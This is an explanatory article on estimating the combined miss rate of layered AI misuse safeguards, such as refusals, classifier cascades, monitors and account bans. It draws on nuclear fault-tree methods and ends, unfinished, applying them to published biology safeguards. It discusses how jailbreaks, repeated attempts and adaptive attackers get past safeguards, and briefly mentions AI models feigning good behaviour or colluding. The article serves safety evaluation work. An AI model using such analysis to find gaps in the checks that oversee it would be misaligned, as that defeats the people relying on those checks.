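# Combining failure rates in layered AI safeguards that fail in several ways

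## Layers, failure modes and the ways to combine their rates

Companies that run large AI models use several safeguards against misuse at once. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. A classifier, usually a smaller model that labels text as harmful or harmless, checks the model's inputs and outputs. A monitor reviews conversations afterwards, and staff close the accounts of users who keep trying to misuse the model. Engineers call this defence in depth, and nuclear plants also rely on it, because no single protection is good enough alone. Each safeguard has a measurable error rate, but developers and regulators want one figure for the whole system, the share of harmful use that gets past every safeguard.

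Combining the separate failure rates takes only elementary probability, but it is easy to get the result wrong by a large factor. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 10^-10. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, the probability is 0.1, and nine of the ten techniques add nothing. The two results differ by a factor of a billion, even though the individual failure rates are the same. A single technique that fails with probability 0.01 would be ten times less likely to fail than the correlated ten, but far more likely to fail than the independent ten.

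The usual argument for layering assumes that layers fail independently, so their failure rates can be multiplied. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states this product rule and its condition, and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

### Layers and modes

A safeguard layer is a component meant to stop misuse, such as a classifier, a monitor or the model's own refusal. Its miss rate is the share of harmful attempts in a stated set that it fails to stop. The joint miss rate is the share of those attempts that every layer fails to stop.

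Most layers can miss in more than one way, and each distinct way is a failure mode. Take a monitor in which software flags conversations and an employee reads the flagged ones. It misses a harmful conversation if the software scores the text too low, or if the employee misjudges it, or if the queue is so long that nobody reads it in time. Any one of these is enough, so the modes of a layer combine by OR. Redundant layers combine by AND: if each of two layers can stop an attempt by itself, the attempt gets through only when both miss it. (Engineers draw such ANDs and ORs as a diagram called a fault tree.)

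Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of checks on the actions of AI agents, points out that a stack misses only if every layer misses, but raises an alarm if any one layer does. Adding a redundant layer can therefore lower the joint miss rate or leave it unchanged, but it can't reduce the number of false alarms, where the system blocks harmless requests, and may increase it.

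### Sums, products and bounds

Let p1 = 0.10 and p2 = 0.05, and read them first as the rates of two failure modes in one layer. The layer's miss rate is the probability that at least one mode occurs:

P(1 or 2) = p1 + p2 − P(1 and 2)

We subtract the probability that both modes occur because adding p1 and p2 counts those attempts twice. Without the subtraction, the sum is 0.15. If the modes are independent, the exact figure is 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) = 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145. For any number of independent modes, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each does not occur.

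If the same two numbers are instead the miss rates of two redundant layers that fail independently, the joint miss rate is their product, 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. This is lower than the earlier 0.145 only because a different gate joins the numbers.

Even if nobody knows how the failures depend on each other, the individual rates still limit the combined ones. The probability of at least one failure is no smaller than the largest rate and no larger than the sum of the rates (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1), which here means between 0.10 and 0.15. The probability that both layers fail is at most the smaller rate, 0.05, because any attempt that both layers miss is also one that the better layer misses. It can be as low as zero, unless the two rates add up to more than 1, which makes some overlap unavoidable.

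The independence assumption matters much less for the modes of one layer, which combine by OR, than for redundant layers, which combine by AND. For the modes of one layer, the true rate is between 0.10 and 0.15, so the independence estimate of 0.145 cannot be far wrong. For redundant layers, the product of their rates is near the bottom of the possible range and the true rate may be ten times as high, so independence is a strong assumption.

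To say where in the range a pair of layers lies, one needs a measure of how far they miss the same attempts. The usual one is phi, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 if the layers fail independently and positive if they tend to miss together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out the identity that links it to the joint miss rate:

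joint = p1·p2 + phi · √( p1(1 − p1) · p2(1 − p2) )

This is exact for any two layers that look at the same input. In the example, the square root is 0.0654, so with phi at 0.3 the joint miss rate is 0.005 + 0.0196, or about 0.025. Even a correlation of 0.3 makes the joint miss rate five times the product estimate. The second layer is still worth having, because it cuts the share of attempts that get through from 10% to 2.5%. That is a fourfold improvement, compared with twentyfold if the layers were independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer but does not remove it, as long as that layer blocks anything the first lets in.

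The table gives both readings of the two rates under different assumptions about how the failures overlap.

| How the failures overlap | At least one fails (modes, OR) | Both fail (redundant layers, AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0.150 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.145 | 0.005 |
| phi = 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| As much as possible | 0.100 | 0.050 |

Each row adds up to 0.15, which is the first formula rearranged. Overlap moves probability from one column to the other, which lowers the failure rate of a layer with several modes but raises the failure rate of a stack of layers.

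One trap remains in reading phi. It can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal, since otherwise the weaker layer must sometimes miss where the stronger one does not. Yang gives the ceiling, with p1 now standing for the smaller rate:

phi_max = √( p1(1 − p2) / ( p2(1 − p1) ) )

For layers with miss rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the maximum phi is 0.69. At that value the joint miss rate is 0.05, the same as the stronger layer's alone, so the weaker layer contributes nothing. A reader who assumed the maximum was 1 would think the layers were still partly independent. Yang therefore reports both phi and phi divided by its maximum, which makes pairs with different miss rates easier to compare.

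### Cascades

Two checks run in sequence are often not redundant layers. Running an accurate classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so developers put a lighter one in front of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. A light classifier screens every exchange between user and model and passes only those it flags, about 10% of traffic, to a larger and more accurate one.

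In a cascade, the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, and an exchange is blocked only if both stages flag it. Misses therefore combine as an OR, meaning that a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. The cascade's miss rate can't be lower than that of its weaker stage or higher than the sum of the two, so stage miss rates of 0.10 and 0.05 on the same attempts give a combined rate between 0.10 and 0.15. In return, the cascade costs less to run. It also raises fewer false alarms, because blocking a harmless exchange takes an error at both stages.

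The remedy is to make the first stage very sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of the examples in their internal attack collections. They could do this because a flag at that stage triggers a second check, not a refusal. If the first stage in the example had a miss rate of 0.01 instead of 0.10, the cascade's miss rate would be at most 0.06, close to that of the second stage alone. Cunningham and colleagues' own test is consistent with this. Hired attackers found serious vulnerabilities in the cascade at a rate of 0.00878 per thousand queries, against 0.00885 for an earlier system in which one large classifier read everything. But these rates are based on only five and two vulnerabilities respectively, and the cascade also used newer underlying models, so the comparison cannot show that adding the first stage did not weaken protection.

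*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a variant for Google's models. The first stage is a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and needs very little compute. The designers set two thresholds on the probe's score, and only cases that score between them go to the second stage, a prompted language model that needs more compute. The second stage's total compute use therefore depends on how far apart the thresholds are.

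Real systems mix the two forms, so the rates within each layer are combined first, and then the rates across layers. Suppose a model is trained to refuse harmful requests but fails to refuse 20% of them, and a cascade with a miss rate of 0.145 stands behind it. The refusal is one layer and the whole cascade is another, so the product estimate for the pair is 0.2 × 0.145 = 0.029. Multiplying 0.2 by the separate miss rates of the cascade's two stages would give 0.001, which is wrong.

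### When a simple sum misleads

Adding up the rates of all failure modes is quick and is considered cautious, because the sum is never lower than the probability that at least one of them occurs. But the sum can be far too high when modes overlap. With small rates the excess is slight, for example a sum of 0.15 against a true probability of 0.145. With large rates the sum can exceed 1, which no probability can. Ten independent modes at 0.2 each add up to 2, while the probability that at least one occurs is 0.89. The excess is worse when a failure requires all the modes to occur together. If two redundant layers have miss rates of 0.1 and 0.05, the sum is 0.15, but the rate at which both miss cannot exceed 0.05.

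The sum can also be too low, which is the more dangerous error because people expect the sum to be a safe upper limit. That guarantee covers only the listed failure modes, at their true rates. If nobody thought of a mode, the sum leaves out the failures it causes.

A failure rate measured against one kind of attacker does not carry over to another. Yang measured miss rates on fixed collections of agent actions, with nobody adapting to the checks, and warns that the results describe those collections rather than the worst case, because an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Adding up such rates for a system that faces determined attackers underestimates its failure rate, however carefully the addition is done.

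Repeated attempts also make a safeguard more likely to fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with p = 0.01: one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and 90 attempts succeed at least once about 60% of the time. The paper adds that the formula may not describe attackers who adapt, or requests that differ in difficulty. Differences in difficulty matter a good deal. If every request has a 1% chance on each try, about 60% of requests succeed at least once in 90 tries. If one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, the average on a single try is still 1%, but the share of successful requests stays at 1% after 90 tries.

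Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw an effect of this kind in experiments on two Llama 2 chat models. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 across most settings of the model's randomness. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses, however, rose as the randomness increased, because more requests moved from almost no chance to a small one. So a per-attempt average does not fix the total, and one needs to know how the chances are spread over requests. (An account ban in the middle of the series changes the sum again, a problem that statisticians treat under the name of competing risks.)

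Layers can also interfere with each other. The identity for the joint miss rate assumes that both layers see the same input, but Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a deployed stack usually runs its layers in sequence. If the first layer alters the prompt or puts a warning in front of it, the second sees different text from the text used to measure its miss rate. Its miss rate inside the stack may then be higher or lower than its rate alone. Finding out which requires a measurement on the assembled system, because it can't be calculated from the separate rates.

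### Expected numbers and probabilities

Expected numbers of incidents can always be added, even when the incidents depend on one another. If 100 abusive accounts each have a 0.01 chance of causing an incident this month, the expected number of incidents is 1, whether or not the accounts succeed independently. The chance of at least one incident does depend on this. If the accounts are independent, it is 63%. If they all rely on the same weakness, which is open with probability 0.01, it is 1%, but if one incident occurs, all 100 do.

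Expected numbers of incidents can be added without considering correlations when the goal is to estimate average harm over a long period and two incidents are twice as bad as one. Someone who must prevent a particular catastrophe from ever happening needs the probability of at least one incident, which does depend on correlations. Adding expected numbers also requires counting each incident only once. If an attempt gets through because two failure modes occurred together, adding the counts for both modes would count that incident twice.

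### Rates of what?

All the formulas above assume that the rates are shares of the same thing. In practice, safeguard figures are given per prompt, per type of request, per account or per month, and it is often unclear from the label which one is meant. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the common "attack success rate" is the share of goals the attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal is one harmful request in the test set, and the attacker may have had many tries at it. They discuss an earlier comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and another 0.31 on the same model. The first figure came from choosing the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the second from a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so the two figures give little evidence about which method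 is better.

Three figures for the Anthropic cascade have three more denominators. The 0.00878 counts serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries by hired attackers, and many of those queries were presumably exploratory. The designers calibrated the second stage to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of chat logs. The 10% that reaches the second stage is a share of all traffic, nearly all of it harmless. None of these figures is a miss rate, and they can't be meaningfully added or multiplied together.

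Failure rates in different units need to be converted to a common unit before they are combined. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of harmful prompts and the staff fail to close 5% of abusive accounts within a month. Multiplying these rates gives 0.001, which has no useful meaning because one rate is per prompt and the other is per account per month. If an abusive account sends 50 harmful prompts in a month, the classifier is expected to miss one of them, and the chance that it misses at least one is 64% if the misses are independent. Both the 64% and the 5% are per account per month, so it now makes sense to ask how the two layers work together.

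### Ten techniques again

Dung and Mai examined whether real safety techniques are closer to the independent case or the correlated one. They studied alignment techniques, which aim to ensure that an AI system does not itself cause harm, and not the safeguards that stop a user from misusing one. They took seven techniques and judged whether each was vulnerable to each of seven failure modes. They define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a tendency of models to feign good behaviour early in training.

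Dung and Mai conclude from the table that the cheap techniques share almost all their failure modes: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Relying on these alone therefore carries high risk. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal states directly, overlap less and would between them cover most of the modes if anyone can make them work together. With six of the seven techniques, a model may still apply what it learned in training to new situations in a harmful way.

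The paper calls its analysis exploratory and its list of modes incomplete, and that caution is warranted because the entries are judgements from the literature, with no measured rates behind them. The table and the text also disagree in places. In the table, the technique of iterated amplification is not prone to deception or to collusion between AI systems, but in the text it is possibly prone to both. Sharing a failure mode also doesn't mean that two techniques' failures are perfectly correlated. The condition that could make both fail may never arise, or only one of them may fail when it does.

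Even so, when there are many layers, a small chance of a shared failure can greatly raise the probability that they all fail. In the earlier example, ten techniques each have a failure rate of 0.1. If one condition with a probability of 0.01 defeats all ten, and they otherwise fail independently, then any two of them have a phi of only 0.09, which few tests would detect. The probability that all ten fail is 0.01, a hundred million times the product estimate, and nearly all of it comes from that one condition.

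## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study: fault trees and common causes

Nuclear engineers encountered shared failures decades before AI developers did. In the mid-1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hired a contractor to estimate how often a reactor would have a catastrophic accident. The estimates ranged from 10^-8 to 10^-16 per year. At the lowest rate, a reactor would average one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls the estimates impossibly optimistic. AEC staff attributed the error to common causes, which are single events or weaknesses that make several protections fail together. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly.

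In 1972 the AEC began a much larger attempt. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people over three years. The result was NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, after its report number. Rasmussen's team calculated the chance of an accident from the failure rates of the parts and the error rates of the people who operate and maintain them. The team could not count past accidents, because commercial reactors of the kind it studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. But pumps, valves and switches fail fairly often, in chemical plants and coal-fired power stations as well as in reactors, and there were records of those failures.

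### Building the tree

The study's main tool was the fault tree, which engineers had recently used on the Minuteman missile. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) later set out the method for the NRC in *Fault Tree Handbook*. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes that handbook as the leading technical source on the method. The same steps apply to any set of protections, including AI safeguards.

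The analyst first defines the unwanted event, or top event, which has to be exact. "The cooling fails" is too vague, because a system with three pumps may need only two of them, and a pump that works in normal conditions may not work in a room full of steam. Rasmussen's team decided how much of the redundant equipment each system needed and counted anything less as complete failure. For some systems they drew several trees, one for each set of accident conditions.

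Next the analyst lists what could directly cause the top event and joins these causes with an OR gate or an AND gate. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping when every branch ends in a basic failure whose rate is available from records.

The NRC study illustrates this with a loss of electric power to a reactor's safety systems. These need alternating current (AC) for energy and direct current (DC) for the controls that switch the AC on. Losing either disables them, so the first gate is an OR. AC can come from the grid or from on-site diesel generators, so it is lost only if both fail, and the second gate is an AND. The study uses a probability of 0.001 for loss of AC and 0.001 for loss of DC, and adds them to get 0.002.

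We can take this example one level further with invented numbers. Suppose the plant has a single diesel generator, and that on an occasion when it needs emergency power the basic failures have these probabilities:

- D, the DC supply fails: 0.001
- G, the outside grid fails: 0.02
- A, the generator itself fails to start: 0.03
- B, the generator's cooling pump fails: 0.02

The generator also needs DC to start, so D appears twice in the tree:

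power lost = D OR ( G AND ( A OR B OR D ) )

### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is any combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the top event. Multiplying out the expression above gives four: D alone, G with A, G with B, and G with D. The last is superfluous because D cuts the power whether or not the grid has failed. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a page in the manual for a reliability program, defines a cut set as minimal if removing any one of its failures leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. Here the minimal cut sets are {D}, {G, A} and {G, B}.

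The list is useful even without numbers because it shows which single failures would defeat the whole system, however much redundancy there is elsewhere. These are the cut sets with only one member.

Reducing the tree also prevents a serious error. Suppose two redundant pumps each fail with probability 0.01, and both run off one power supply that fails with probability 0.001. Each pump is then unavailable with probability of about 0.011. Working up the tree gate by gate gives 0.011 × 0.011, or about 0.00012, at the AND gate, but this treats the one supply as two independent ones. The minimal cut sets are {supply}, with probability 0.001, and {pump 1, pump 2}, with probability 0.0001. Together they give about 0.0011, nine times the gate-by-gate figure.

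### Putting numbers on the tree

If the basic failures are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its members. In the electric power example, that gives 0.001 for {D}, 0.0006 for {G, A} and 0.0004 for {G, B}. Three standard methods combine these into a probability for the top event.

The quickest is to add them:

P(top) ≈ 0.001 + 0.0006 + 0.0004 = 0.002

Engineers call this the rare-event approximation. The sum is never lower than the true probability that at least one of the listed cut sets occurs.

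The second way gives an upper bound that is a little tighter:

P(top) ≤ 1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.0006)(1 − 0.0004) = 0.001999

This bound would be exact if the cut sets were independent, but G belongs to two of them, so a grid failure makes both more likely. Shared members make cut sets overlap more than independent events would, so the true probability is below the bound. Unlike the sum, the bound can't exceed 1. It holds for trees with only AND and OR gates and independent basic failures.

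The third way, inclusion and exclusion, is exact. It adds the cut sets, subtracts the probability of each pair occurring together, and adds back the probability of all three:

P(top) = 0.002 − (0.0000006 + 0.0000004 + 0.000012) + 0.000000012 = 0.001987

The largest pair term is for {G, A} and {G, B} together. It equals 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.02, with G counted only once because a single grid failure contributes to both.

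The exact method requires seven terms for three cut sets and more than a million for twenty, and a real reactor tree has far more than twenty cut sets. Analysts can instead stop after the pairs. The true value is then at least that result and at most the simple sum over cut sets.

The table shows the results, along with what happens if all four basic failures are ten times as likely.

| Method | Original rates | Rates ten times as high |
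|---|---|---|
| Sum over basic failures (wrong) | 0.071 | 0.71 |
| Sum over minimal cut sets | 0.002000 | 0.110 |
| Upper bound | 0.001999 | 0.107 |
| Exact | 0.001987 | 0.097 |

The first row is wrong because it adds up the basic failure modes instead of the minimal cut sets, which gives a figure 36 times too high at the original rates. It counts every grid failure as a loss of power, even though the plant has a generator for that case. The two sums agree only if every basic failure is a cut set by itself, meaning the tree has only OR gates.

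The sum over cut sets is accurate when it is small and the cut sets rarely occur together. It is less than 1% too high at the original rates and 13% too high at the higher rates. PTC's *Application Example for FTA Calculation Methods* includes a tree whose exact result is 0.1855, while the methods that use cut sets give between 0.1963 and 0.21. Errors of this size hardly matter in a reactor study, where the input rates are much less certain. A missing cut set matters much more, and none of the three methods can reveal it.

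Rasmussen's team gave most component failure rates a range whose high end was 10 or 100 times its low end, and for a few it was 1,000 times. To carry this uncertainty through the fault tree, a computer drew a random value for each rate from its range, calculated the probability of the top event, and repeated this many times. The result is a distribution of probabilities for the top event, and the wider it is, the less anyone should trust its middle value.

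### Event trees

A fault tree describes the failure of one system, but an accident usually involves several systems in sequence. The team had planned to use fault trees for the whole analysis, but found them badly suited to accidents in which safety systems affect one another. So they added event trees, which businesses already used to make decisions.

An event tree starts with an initiating event and follows it forwards in time, splitting into a success branch and a failure branch at each system that could affect the outcome. In the NRC study's example, a large pipe breaks, and the outcome then depends, in order, on electric power, emergency cooling of the reactor core, removal of radioactivity from the air inside the building, and the containment building. Four two-way splits give 16 paths, but many of these are physically impossible. Without electric power, none of the other systems works,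 so that branch doesn't split again. If the emergency cooling fails, the core melts and the molten fuel eventually gets through the containment whatever else happens. Removing such paths leaves seven.

The fault trees supply the conditional probability at each split, which is the chance that the system fails given everything that has already happened on the path. The same system can therefore have different failure probabilities at different splits. The analyst calculates the frequency of a path by multiplying the yearly frequency of the initiating event by the conditional probabilities along the path.

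A made-up case shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years, electric power fails with probability 0.002, and the cooling and the radioactivity removal each fail with probability 0.01 when they have power. If all these failures were independent, a break followed by the failure of all three systems would have a frequency of 0.0001 × 0.002 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 2 × 10^-11 per year. But a loss of power always disables the other two systems, so the frequency is at least 0.0001 × 0.002, or 2 × 10^-7 per year, ten thousand times as high. Rasmussen's team made such corrections throughout and found that they often raised the predicted probability of an accident significantly.

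Two different paths can't both happen in the same accident, so their frequencies can be added without correcting for overlap. The team estimated a total frequency of about one in 20,000 per reactor per year for all the paths that end in a melted core, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors they expected in the United States by about 1980. This is far higher than the contractor's estimates of the 1960s. The team also reported that their calculated failure rates for whole systems closely matched experience where there was any. That supports the fault trees but doesn't directly test the core-melt figure, since no such accident had happened.

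### The fire at Browns Ferry

The team had published a draft in August 1974 and was still working on the final version when a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975. Workers had opened a sealed hole to run extra cables through the wall between the Unit 1 reactor building and the cable spreading room, a space under the control room where control and power cables come together. NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975) explains that the workers had put in a temporary seal and were using a candle flame to check it for air leaks. The flame ignited the seal, which contained polyurethane, and the fire spread to the cables.

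Thousands of cables burned for about seven and a half hours. According to NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013), the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit 2's, and only creative action by the operators prevented damage to the reactor. The plant had backups for its safety systems, but the fire damaged the cables of both the systems and their backups, as Lochbaum notes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

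Suppose a reactor has four cooling systems, each of which fails with probability 0.01, and any one of them is enough. A fault tree that contains only pumps and valves has one minimal cut set, with four members and a probability of 10^-8. The shared cable route adds a cut set with a single member, the fire. Even if a fire that disables all four systems has a probability of one in a million, it is a hundred times as likely as four separate failures. An analyst who works from diagrams of pipes and pumps may miss this cut set, because such diagrams don't show where the cables run.

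A fifth cooling system with its cables in the same room would have helped little. After the fire, US plants had to keep redundant safety cables at least 20 feet apart or protect them with fire barriers, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. This requirement directly addresses the single-member cut set.

### The beta factor

Analysts can draw a known shared cause, such as the cable room or a common power supply, into the tree as a basic failure. But they miss some shared causes, and others are too numerous to draw one by one, such as a bad batch of parts, a wrong setting on every instrument, or a mistake in the maintenance manual. The beta-factor model allows for all of these with a single number, beta, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states the central assumption that when the common cause occurs,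 every component in the group fails.

Take two identical trains, as engineers call complete lines of equipment that can each do the job alone. Each fails with probability Q = 0.01, and beta is 0.1. The model splits Q into two parts. The common cause has probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and each train fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. There are now two minimal cut sets, the common cause by itself and the two separate failures together:

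P(both fail) ≈ beta·Q + ((1 − beta)·Q)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.00108

If the trains failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so a beta of only 0.1 makes a joint failure about eleven times as likely. Phi, the correlation between the two failures, is also about 0.1. Beta and phi are nearly equal for any two components with the same low failure probability.

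A third train barely helps. It changes the second term to 0.009³, less than one in a million, and the total falls from 0.00108 to 0.00100. If the trains were independent, the third would cut the probability a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.000001. Under the model, no number of extra trains can bring the result below 0.001. Halving beta to 0.05, say by moving the cables apart or buying the second pump from another manufacturer, lowers the result to 0.00059 with only two trains.

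The model is crude, and PTC calls it the most basic of its kind. Real common causes sometimes disable only two trains out of three, which the model does not represent. It is therefore too pessimistic about a system that still works with one train left, and more elaborate models add parameters for partial failures. Beta is also hard to estimate. An operator with records of 100 pump failures, ten of which had a shared cause, can estimate it at 0.1, but nobody has such records for a new design. The model also counts every excess joint failure as the result of a shared event, although components can fail together because some demands are hard for all of them.

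Rasmussen's team looked for shared causes at every stage, in the event trees, the fault trees and the records of who tests and repairs what, rather than relying on one factor of this sort. They then calculated an upper limit on the effect of undiscovered common causes and re-examined the systems where that effect would have been significant. In many cases, human errors and maintenance contributed more to a system's failure than equipment breakdowns did. The team still named common causes as the most uncertain area of the study.

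### The Lewis review

The study drew heavy criticism, much of it aimed at the executive summary. The summary gave a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, and compared this with the equal chance of a meteor killing that many in a US city. In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall told the NRC that many people believed the report gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but condemned much of the study's use of it.

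The reviewers, whom Bartel quotes, credited the study with making reactor safety research "more rational", working out the structure of many accident sequences, and showing how to calculate the risk of those sequences for which data exist. They endorsed using these methods in regulation. They also thought the study had shown that regulators paid too little attention to small coolant leaks, human error and transients (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down).

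The reviewers objected to what the trees left out and to how the study set its margins of error. They said it had not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error, and had considered only accidents that begin at full power. They also found its weather model suspect and its assumptions about evacuation too hopeful. According to an NRC account, they called some of the calculations "indefensible". Lewis explained their main point in 1979 on *Nuclear Reactors*, a television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. He said the group had no reason to believe that the study overstated or understated the risk, but was sure that it greatly understated the uncertainty.

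Rasmussen's team had argued that an error of a factor of ten or more is often tolerable when the probabilities are so small. That is reasonable for deciding which accidents deserve attention first, since a ranking can stay the same despite large errors. But it is a weak defence of comparing reactor accidents with meteors, because the comparison suggests that both numbers are equally reliable. The industry took a different view. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which set the review beside studies by the Electric Power Research Institute, argued that the results were at most four times too optimistic and more probably too pessimistic.

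The NRC responded in a policy statement on 18 January 1979. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary, agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate, and warned against uncritical use of the absolute values of risk. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Chilk (1979) passed on the Commission's instruction telling staff to send out the study only with the Lewis report and the new statement. Newspapers reported the NRC's response as a repudiation of the whole study, although the Commission had said it contained important insights.

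Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Backup pumps failed to work because of a maintenance error, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and misleading instruments led the operators to think the valve had closed. The study had ranked this type of accident, a small loss of coolant made worse by human error, as more important than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. The NRC then funded research on fires, earthquakes and operator error, the gaps the reviewers had named. In 2015 Robert Budnitz, one of the seven reviewers, told an NRC audience that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right", though he still thought it had understated its uncertainties.

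## OpenAI's biology safeguards drawn as a fault tree

To draw a fault tree, an analyst needs to know how the safeguards connect and how often each one fails. OpenAI has published the design of the safeguards meant to keep its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, along with some of their failure rates. An analyst can draw the tree from this, but has to invent the missing rates.

### The design

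In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates software for its user. The company also published the agent's system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Under the company's rules, a model at this level might help a novice produce a known biological threat and needs extra safeguards.

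One layer is the model itself, which OpenAI trained to refuse every request for help with weapons and to give no detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, meaning research that could be used for either medicine or an attack.

A monitor with two tiers sits behind the model. A fast topic classifier decides whether a piece of text concerns biology. If it does, the text goes to a reasoning monitor, a language model that determines where the text falls in OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats, and so whether the user may see it. The monitor checks all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final output.

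OpenAI also looks for users who are trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human reviewers scan conversations, and OpenAI bans the accounts they identify. In extreme cases, it may inform the police.

The monitor's two tiers form a cascade, like the Anthropic system described earlier, so a miss at either tier lets the text through. The first tier's task is easier here because it only has to recognise whether the text is about biology, not whether it is harmful.

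OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published 14 months later for a much more capable model, describes the same basic design. The topic tier now has several classifiers, some of which read the model's internal activity, and text goes to the reasoning monitor if any of them flags it. The tier therefore misses only if all its classifiers miss. In higher-risk uses, the classifiers that read internal activity can also pause an answer partway through generation until a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

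### The published rates

The card for ChatGPT agent gives one figure for the model and one for each of the monitor's two tiers. The tier figures are recall, the share of relevant cases that a classifier catches, so each tier's miss rate is 1 minus its recall.

| Part | Result | Missed | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, ChatGPT agent | 0.879 safe | 12.1% | Challenging prompts from attackers with biosafety-relevant doctorates |
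| Model, ChatGPT agent | 0.969 safe | 3.1% | Filtered, adversarial sample of users' real prompts |
| Topic classifier, ChatGPT agent | Recall 0.960 | 4.0% | Text representative of ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels for biology |
| Reasoning monitor, ChatGPT agent | Recall 0.838 | 16.2% | Jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and borderline cases |
| Model, Astra | 0.998 safe | 0.2% | Severe biology requests from synthetic, red-team and real prompts |
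| Model, Astra | 0.970 safe | 3.0% | Dual-use biology requests from the same kinds of source |

(A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, and a red team is a group that attacks a system in order to test it.)

These rates come from different test sets and don't all measure the same thing. The topic classifier's 4% is the share of all biology content that it misses, and most of that content is harmless. Its miss rate on harmful attempts could be lower, since a plain question about a dangerous virus is obviously biology. It could also be higher if attackers disguise their questions as something else. The reasoning monitor's 16.2% probably overstates its miss rate on typical harmful requests, since OpenAI chose some of the test cases because an earlier version had failed on them.

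The card for ChatGPT agent gives no joint miss rate for the model and the monitor, and no miss rate for account enforcement. OpenAI tested enforcement once, by sending two days of red-team traffic through the process. The system queued every red teamer active in that period for human review, and staff banned them all. That is a good result, but red teamers attack openly and often. A patient user who asks one suspicious question a week would be harder to spot.

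For Astra, OpenAI reports the two-tier monitor's end-to-end performance instead of reporting each tier separately. This is an improvement for calculating a combined figure, because a measurement of the whole cascade already includes any overlap between the tiers' misses. But it doesn't show which tier causes the misses and therefore needs repair.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, provides the closest thing to a figure for the whole stack. In its tests, Astra with safeguards in place refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 17.1% is not a rate of serious failures, because SecureBio drew up its own list of what to refuse and had noted in its assessment of the earlier model that the answers that get through can vary a lot in risk.

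A model's miss rate can depend heavily on the test set. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, gave safe responses 94.3% of the time on the severe biology requests in the table's Astra rows, but it refused only 10.3% of the time on a fixed set of severe biology jailbreaks. OpenAI says the low score is expected because attacker models wrote those prompts to break earlier models. A fault tree needs one number for "the model complies", and these results give two candidates, 5.7% and 89.7%.

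### Drawing the tree

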